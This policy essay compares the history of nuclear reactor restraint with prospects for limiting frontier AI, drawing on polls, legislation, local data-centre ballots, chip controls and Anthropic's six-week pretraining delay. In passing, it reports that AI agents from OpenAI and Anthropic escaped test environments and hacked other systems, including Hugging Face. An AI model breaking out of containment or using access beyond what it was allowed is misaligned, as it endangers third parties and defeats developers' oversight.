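AI ranked last among the 13 voter issues in Semafor's poll. The interviews took place in the first half of September, so some may have come just before alarm peaked. *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (Jain, 2026) reports a similar result from before the disclosures, in a survey of 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June. Twenty-seven percent thought it likely that AI would drive humanity extinct, but only 6 percent named AI as one of their two most important issues. Among those who thought extinction likely, more than nine in ten did not name AI.

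It is a little unfair to say that voters don't care about AI, because someone who can pick only two issues may choose rent and medical bills and still care about AI. People may also doubt that their vote would change anything. Ortutay and Sanders report that about four in ten Americans trust neither party on AI, and only about half of Democrats and Republicans think their own party is better equipped to handle it. Still, a politician reading these figures would conclude that most voters favor a limit on AI but that supporting one would win few votes.

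In West Germany, by contrast, enough people cared about reactors above all else to put the Greens in parliament in 1983. The party won only 5.6 percent of the vote, a much smaller share than the 38 percent in Quinnipiac's poll who are very concerned about human survival.

Distrust of the companies could last longer than the fear. In the Quinnipiac poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies and 3 percent had a lot, even though no AI company had yet been through anything like the Fukushima meltdowns. If something worse happens, the companies will not have the goodwill that nuclear operators had before their accidents.

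### Congress, the president and the courts

Members of Congress have proposed bills to pause frontier AI development, to ban superintelligence (AI that far surpasses people at almost everything), and to require a kill switch for shutting down a dangerous model. None has become law.

Trump has opposed a slowdown because he fears that China would gain an advantage, but slightly fewer than half of the adults in the AP-NORC poll rated competing with China as highly important. Sixty-seven percent disapproved of his handling of AI, though many of them probably disapprove of him in general. A Fox News poll in December 2025 found that about eight in ten voters preferred careful development, while about two in ten preferred moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she did not see why America had to do something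 just because others were doing it.

But Trump can veto a bill, and overriding a veto takes two thirds of each house. The growing gap between the parties matters more for AI than it would have for reactors. In Kolb's study, political division helped the opponents of reactors, who only had to obstruct building. Division hinders people who want a federal limit on AI, because they have to get a new law passed.

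In the meantime, California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, according to the *Los Angeles Times*. A lawsuit doesn't need a majority in Congress or the president's signature, but it is slow and concerns one company's past conduct. If California wins, every developer will have a financial reason to contain its tests better, but not a reason to build less capable models.

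The European Commission plans to open formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic as soon as December, Reuters reported on the 4th, citing Bloomberg. Both companies had disclosed that their agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. The Commission can act because the European Union already had a law in place, the AI Act. Since August 2026, the act has allowed the Commission to evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their sale in Europe and fine their makers up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover. Germany similarly had an earlier nuclear phase-out law in 2011, which it could return to within months. Some lawyers argue, however, that the AI Act exempts research and so does not cover accidents during testing, which is when these happened.

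Regulators can hardly avoid investigating what a company admits in its own report. But a company that expects a fine for publishing such a report may write a vaguer one next time. That would matter because much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from the developers.

### Company plans for "the day after"

Axios reported on 9 October, the day Anthropic published its findings, that AI companies were planning for "the day after" a catastrophe. The nuclear utilities, by contrast, set up their joint safety institute only after Three Mile Island.

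Such planning could help the public as well as the companies if it prepared them to tell the truth quickly. After Fukushima, the operator's slow admissions gave people reason to doubt what it said. But the planning could also serve the companies alone, because governments tend to use whatever legislation is at hand after a disaster, and the firms can afford to have a draft ready.

Anthropic had already been circulating a confidential draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October. Safety advocates called it weaker than the main bill before Congress. Under Anthropic's draft, the government could block a model only by convincing a court that a catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, though Anthropic described that part as "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. Overriding state laws did worst of the proposals that the AI Policy Institute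 tested on voters in June. Nothing links this draft to the plans Axios described, and a company that wants regulation has to propose something. Still, a frightened Congress might end up passing a bill that a developer wrote.

### Whether a larger event would change the outcome

Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for work that led to modern AI, thinks the real shock is still to come. He told the *Guardian* in November that "either later this year or next year we'll see Chernobyl" (quoted in Landymore, 2026, *AI Godfather Says to Get Ready for a Chernobyl-Style "Blackout"*). He imagines an AI-driven attack on energy systems that causes a huge brownout and takes down power grids or the financial system for a long time. He says the world could recover, but its leaders "other than Trump" would take notice.

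Unlike the disclosures, a blackout like that would directly affect millions of people, and some would die when heating or hospital equipment failed. It would make AI a higher political priority faster than any report could.

It might not lead to restraint, and the history of Chernobyl gives little support to Hinton's view. Fallout reached both West Germany and France, but protests surged only in West Germany, where a campaign backed by a large party was already under way. In 2026 many people in the United States are worried about AI, but no major party there has made limiting AI its cause.

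The public would also have to agree on what had happened. Nobody doubted that a reactor had caused the Chernobyl disaster. Hinton acknowledges that the blackout he describes could be caused by AI acting on its own or by people directing it, and in the second case many Americans would blame the attackers. If the attackers worked for a foreign government, Washington might well conclude that it should build better AI sooner.

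Sceptics can point out that half a year of frightening news has led to bills, a lawsuit and some planned investigations, but no federal limit. Voters rejected data centres in local ballots in November, and Anthropic delayed training its next model by some weeks, but neither is a national rule. On this view, fear without visible harm leads politicians to introduce legislation but do little more.

That is a fair description, though five months is too short to prove it. Laws can come long after an accident, as Belgium's phase-out law did seventeen years after Chernobyl. Alarm could also fade, as it partly did within months of Three Mile Island. The American polls described here all predate Anthropic's October report, so they cannot show whether September's alarm has lasted. AI's place at the bottom of the list of 13 issues is stronger evidence for the sceptics than the absence of a law. If AI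 ranks near the top of the next such list without a disaster in between, the sceptics will have to reconsider.

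## Whether the means that stopped reactors exist for frontier AI

Frontier AI shares few of the conditions that stopped reactors or kept them stopped. American towns can refuse a data centre, and dozens voted for limits in November 2026, but the developer can usually build somewhere else. No American regulator has to approve a model before a company trains or releases it. The supply of advanced chips, which depends on very few companies, is the closest equivalent to the obstacles that reactors faced. So far the United States has used that supply to hold back China, not to slow AI at home.

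### Permission to build

An American reactor could not operate until the NRC licensed it, so the regulator could stop a finished plant by doing nothing. American AI laws let developers go ahead without a licence. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act adds similar duties from January 2027, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Illinois will also require yearly independent audits from 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). New York's fine for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue for the smallest company the law covers.

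Federal law offers little more. A reader commenting on the blog of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, points out that no federal statute explicitly mentions frontier training runs or capability caps. A president would probably have to stretch emergency powers that nobody has used to slow a technology.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wants Congress to give the government the power to block a model's release, or its training and use inside the company, if the risk to the public is unacceptable. He proposed this in an essay of 30 November, which Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project quotes in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Lifland supports the proposal but expects disputed decisions, because nobody can yet measure the risks well.

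Nuclear regulators had the same difficulty, and their doubts kept reactors waiting for licences. Under Amodei's wording, a model would apparently go ahead unless the government stepped in, so regulators with the same doubts would tend to let it through. According to *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Amodei also wants states to remain free to go further than federal law in most areas. That would preserve more veto points.

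Courts can make companies pay for carelessness even where no licence is required. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) compares AI with four industries and finds nuclear power the most direct parallel for liability after a catastrophe. A reactor owner who neglects security is liable even for harm that an intruder causes, and the paper proposes applying the same principle to AI companies whose models other people misuse. But liability applies only after the harm, and American law caps what reactor owners must pay. Congress passed that cap in 1957, partly to make reactors easier to build.

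### Local votes on data centres

Opponents of AI have had their clearest victories in local elections. On 3 November 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centres, according to a CNBC count reported in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). They favoured limits in every case except Harwood, North Dakota, according to Bonatesta's *Voters favored limiting data center development in 40 of 41 local ballot measures* (2026). Bonatesta counts five full bans and twelve partial ones. Some of the other votes only expressed opposition.

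Ohio had 21 of the measures. Several of its cities barred data centres that use more than 25 megawatts (Trapnell 2026, *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*). That limit would exclude any data centre suitable for frontier AI. A $15 billion campus planned for OpenAI and Oracle in Port Washington, Wisconsin, would need about 3,500 megawatts, according to Ballotpedia.

Some of these limits may last. In June voters in Monterey Park, California, banned data centres by 10,321 votes to 1,362, and only another vote can lift the ban, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. Elsewhere, referendums on nuclear power outlasted ordinary laws.

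But most of these voters objected to the data centers' local effects and were not trying to prevent a catastrophe. Trapnell lists worries about water, electricity demand, noise and land use. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility bills and pollution. Reactors faced such objections too, as at Bell Station in New York. The motive matters more for AI, because a developer could bring its own power supply, use less water and still train the same model.

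The votes also came while developers could still change their plans. Suffolk County could keep Shoreham closed after its owner had spent billions on it, whereas Port Washington's referendum in April restricted future data centres (Katzenberger, 2026, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*). CoStar reports that some builders are already changing their investment strategies to get ahead of local bans. A model's users don't need to live near the computers that run it, so a company refused by one town can look in another state.

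State governments could close off more of those alternatives. Maine's legislature passed a moratorium on data centres of 20 megawatts or more until November 2027, but the governor vetoed it. By June 2026 several other states had similar bills, according to the Rockefeller Institute (2026). The elections may help such bills pass. Gina Hinojosa, now governor-elect of Texas, had called for a moratorium until the legislature could pass restrictions (Ruddock 2026, *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*). In an October poll in Ohio, 71 percent favoured a temporary ban on new construction. A moratorium in several large states would be much harder to avoid than one in a suburb, especially since few sites have enough spare power.

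### What a year of delay costs

Delay ruined many reactor projects, and AI looks even more vulnerable at first sight, because chips lose value much faster than reactors. The table uses illustrative round numbers, not data from real projects. It assumes that the reactor owner and the chip owner have each spent $10 billion, pay 10 percent interest and write off the asset in equal yearly amounts.

| | Finished reactor | AI chips |
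|---|---|---|
| Years over which the owner writes it off | 40 | 5 |
| Value lost in one idle year | $0.25 billion | $2 billion |
| Interest for that year | $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Total cost of the idle year | $1.25 billion | $3 billion |

An idle year costs the owner of the chips more than twice as much as it costs the owner of a reactor. The reactor figure is probably too high, because a plant that has never run hardly wears out.

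But opponents have much less chance to impose that year in practice. By the formula given earlier for reactors, interest adds about 5 percent to the cost of a data centre that takes two years to build, compared with 78 percent for twelve years of construction. The owner can also install the chips last. A town that blocks the building puts the land and the design work at risk, but usually not the $10 billion.

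If someone does shut a finished data centre, the owner can move or sell the chips, whereas Shoreham's owner could not move its reactor. Moving the chips within three months would limit the loss in the illustration to $750 million. AI also pays back faster. A developer can train a model and start selling it within about a year, so a lender does not have to predict the politics of the 2040s.

These advantages would disappear if a limit applied everywhere, and controlling chips is the most likely way to impose one. Nvidia designs most of the world's AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all the advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only supplier of the machines that print their finest patterns. Governments could therefore restrict large training runs by dealing with a few companies rather than thousands of towns. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) describes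 several proposals to regulate chips the way arms control regulates bomb material. But chips are harder to detect because they give off no radiation. Chip controls also don't stop anyone from using a model that its developer has already released.

### Substitutes and people who gain

Countries that gave up reactors burned coal and gas or bought electricity abroad. If a government halted the development of more capable AI models, people could keep using the ones they already depend on. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues rely on this in their proposal for an international agreement that would stop dangerous advances but preserve access to current, safe applications. This would resemble a moratorium on new reactors more than a phase-out of existing ones.

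A customer who can't buy an advanced American model may get a Chinese one with the same dangers, or worse ones, whereas a coal plant that replaces a reactor does a great deal of harm but cannot melt down. American companies large and small are already adopting Chinese open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026).

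AI also lacks an opponent like the coal industry, since no industry of comparable size sells a direct substitute for it. Many workers have reason to fear AI, but a limit on future models would not save a job that a current model can do. The leading AI companies might profit from rules that kept newcomers out, but they would lose from a general halt.

Politicians may be the group that gains. Trapnell reports that Sherrod Brown made data centres a central part of his winning Senate campaign in Ohio and called his opponent "the face of data centers". Nobody can say how many votes this won him, since it was a good year for Democrats. His campaign is still the closest American parallel to the German parties that took up the anti-nuclear cause, although he campaigned against data centres rather than frontier models.

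### Falling behind, and starting again

An AI company that slows down could lose its customers to competitors within months, whereas a utility that gave up a reactor kept its customers because in most places they had no other supplier. Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models, in a passage posted by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

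Amodei considers this lead large enough for reasonable precautions, and would protect it by restraining China in other ways. Lifland, however, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which the United States could not sustain alone. Lifland would pause as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious about negotiating, and then seek a deal. If talks failed, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing to China.

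The lead would allow some months of caution, as Amodei says, but Lifland is right that it would not allow years. China's shortage of chips does not lengthen the lead as much as one might hope. Epoch AI's *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (2026) estimates that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest. If Chinese models are nevertheless only months behind, a shortage of chips alone does not keep a rival far behind.

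An agreement with China would need inspection, since neither side trusts the other. But the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that domestic rules may be a good place to start.

AI is also easy to restart. Germany cannot simply reopen reactors that workers have dismantled, but a company can store a model as a file and run it again once the law allows it. Chips left idle for five years would be nearly worthless, but newer chips would outperform them. A limit on AI would therefore need political support for as long as it was meant to last.

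Losing suppliers and researchers could make a halt last longer. Chip factories take years to build, and their suppliers might close if orders collapsed, as reactor suppliers did. Researchers would find other work. But open-weight models would remain in use, because nobody can recall the copies.

### Anthropic's six weeks

Amodei announced on 30 November that Anthropic, acting alone, had delayed pretraining for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model does what its developers intend. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company also moved more than 100 technical employees to safety work. Amodei says that no incident prompted the delay, so it is weak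 evidence that the year's disclosures led to restraint.

Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in such a close race. Lifland reports that, in the AI Futures Project's forecasting model, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, though he thinks the forecast slightly underestimates the effect. The postponement is probably much shorter than the delay because research continued, and the next AI model can therefore begin training with better methods.

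Amodei and Lifland can both be right. Losing six weeks takes away a large part of a company's lead of a few months, but a two-day delay in the arrival of dangerous AI hardly matters to the rest of the world. A company that restrains itself alone bears most of the disadvantage, while everyone shares the small benefit. Anthropic had reached a similar conclusion in an earlier report. According to Fudan University's summary of it, a pause by one laboratory would accomplish much less than a joint one and would mainly leave that laboratory behind.

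Lifland expects more from a waiting period, during which a company may not use a new model to improve its successors. Anthropic will experiment with 14 days, and Amodei suggests that the law start with 60 to 90 days. The table gives the AI Futures Project's median estimates of how long each would delay two milestones.

| Waiting period | AI does all AI research | AI can do nearly all office work |
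|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates assume that companies apply the wait throughout the period of fastest progress, and the longer version also assumes that they start in January 2027 and wait after every small improvement. Lifland stresses that the estimates are very uncertain. They come from people who want AI to slow down, but they don't make a strong case for the idea, since even the stronger rule gains only a few months.

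Earlier slowdowns were just as hard to build on. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, said the break-in at Hugging Face had forced OpenAI to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Anthropic's delay came months later, so the two slowdowns never overlapped. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that the industry needs "predictable, verifiable pacing", "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down".

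Others doubt that the companies mean it. *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) noted that Amodei was not worried enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares to the public. Karpf also argued that bank inspectors, whom Amodei offered as a model, are effective only because the government can impose serious penalties. The later delay partly answers the first complaint, because Anthropic gave something up. It does not address the second, because no outside body could have punished the company for starting in November as planned.

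### Whether AI companies are hostages of one another

The American reactor owners who began policing one another after Three Mile Island were "hostages of each other". Trout (2025) applies that phrase to AI in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* An AI company that caused a catastrophe would damage the whole industry's reputation, but it would keep all the profit from cutting corners. Trout adds that good intentions would not solve the problem, because the more developers there are, each judging alone whether a model is safe, the more likely it is that one of them will release a dangerous model by mistake.

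Bhardwaj, in *AI giants are one big mistake away from catastrophe*, uses the same image to make a different point, that if one firm pushes ahead recklessly, the others may feel compelled to follow. Reactor owners rarely faced that pressure. Most had a monopoly in their own region, so a utility that shared a safety lesson lost no business by it. AI companies sell to the same customers, so one company may gain business when another is disgraced.

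The reactor owners' self-policing also had the backing of the NRC, which could revoke licences. Trout recounts that the owners' safety institute once got a plant owner's chief executive removed by passing damaging information to the NRC. An AI industry body in the United States would have no comparable regulator to turn to. Trout thinks the developers' existing association, the Frontier Model Forum, has "a very long way to go".

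Sharing the cost of accidents might not be enough either. From 1975 American reactor owners had to help pay for one another's worst accidents, but they paid only after an accident happened, and they did not create an effective safety body until after Three Mile Island. Trout therefore proposes that the government require frontier developers to insure against catastrophes, preferably through a jointly owned insurer that charges careless members more. This is a sensible way to give companies a stake in their competitors' conduct, but Trout works for a company that sells AI insurance, and there are few past accidents from which to calculate premiums.

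AI companies share some of the reactor owners' predicament. According to Goertzel (2026), in *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Altman and Elon Musk quickly endorsed Amodei's September essay calling for a slower pace, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind did so more cautiously. They evidently see a common danger. But the White House pushed back, and publicly endorsing an essay is a much smaller commitment than letting a competitor's engineers inspect one's laboratory.

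### What earlier comparisons concluded

Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties or the first years of the bomb. Work on domestic safety rules, including those for power plants, is fairly new. The works often mention the same differences between AI and nuclear technology: AI is software, private companies lead its development, it changes quickly, and people disagree about its risks. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, identifies failed approaches to avoid and makes bold proposals easier to discuss.

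That is a reasonable defence of studying nuclear history, but it doesn't show whether restraint would work. Hatz also left out works that discussed the analogy without engaging closely with a nuclear case or theory, which probably excluded some critics of the analogy.

AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* compares nuclear power with two other technologies that people have largely left unused: geoengineering, which here means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, and human challenge trials, in which researchers deliberately infect volunteers to test a vaccine. It concludes that in all three cases strong social norms, especially when regulators enforced them, held back something worth many billions of dollars. Limiting use also slowed improvement, because builders had fewer chances to learn from experience.

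AI Impacts acknowledges several weak points. Its biggest reason for doubt is that nobody may have been able to collect most of the money. Cleaner air from reactors benefits millions of people who never pay the utility for it, whereas an AI company can charge for much of what its models do. A regulator can recognise a reactor early in construction, but may struggle to tell a data centre that is training an AI from one that is updating a search engine. The three cases were also chosen because restraint succeeded, so they cannot show how often it succeeds.

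Jeffrey Heninger, who did the case studies, argues that ordinary regulation could hold AI back for decades without a world government or a police state. American reactor building all but stopped for decades while other industries grew, though people in 1978 might have expected that only a war or an economic collapse could cause this. Heninger thinks AI could be restrained in a similar way because it depends on a few companies and on expensive, traceable chips. He also expects AI methods to improve more slowly once money and talent leave the field.

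The usual reply is that AI pays back too quickly for politicians to give it up. American reactors support that reply, because utilities had nearly stopped ordering them before the strictest rules arrived, whereas AI developers are trying to build as fast as they can. Germany better supports Heninger's argument, since it closed reactors that still made money, but it had a strong anti-nuclear party and decades of preparation.

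Some people want nuclear-style regulation of AI, including David Robinson, who led the writing of OpenAI's safety reports before quitting in 2026. Others fear that such rules would restrain AI as they restrained reactors. AI Impacts calls public support for the present nuclear safety regime "gravely mistaken", and points out that regulators take the blame for approving something that goes wrong but get little credit for approving something useful.

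In its nuclear case study, AI Impacts estimates that the United States would save $16 billion and about 20,000 lives a year if better rules had let reactors replace coal for a fifth of its electricity. The financial saving depends on American builders matching South Korea's construction costs, which are disputed. If the reactors replaced gas instead, the financial saving would be marginal and the lives saved would fall to about 2,000.

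Over-regulating AI could likewise delay medicines and other benefits. But AI Impacts also sees a reason to accept less risk from AI than from reactors. The danger from nuclear power grows roughly with the number of plants, while a single AI system might endanger the whole world. Nuclear regulation has kept serious accidents rare, but it did not prevent Three Mile Island or Fukushima, and a similar record might not be good enough for AI.
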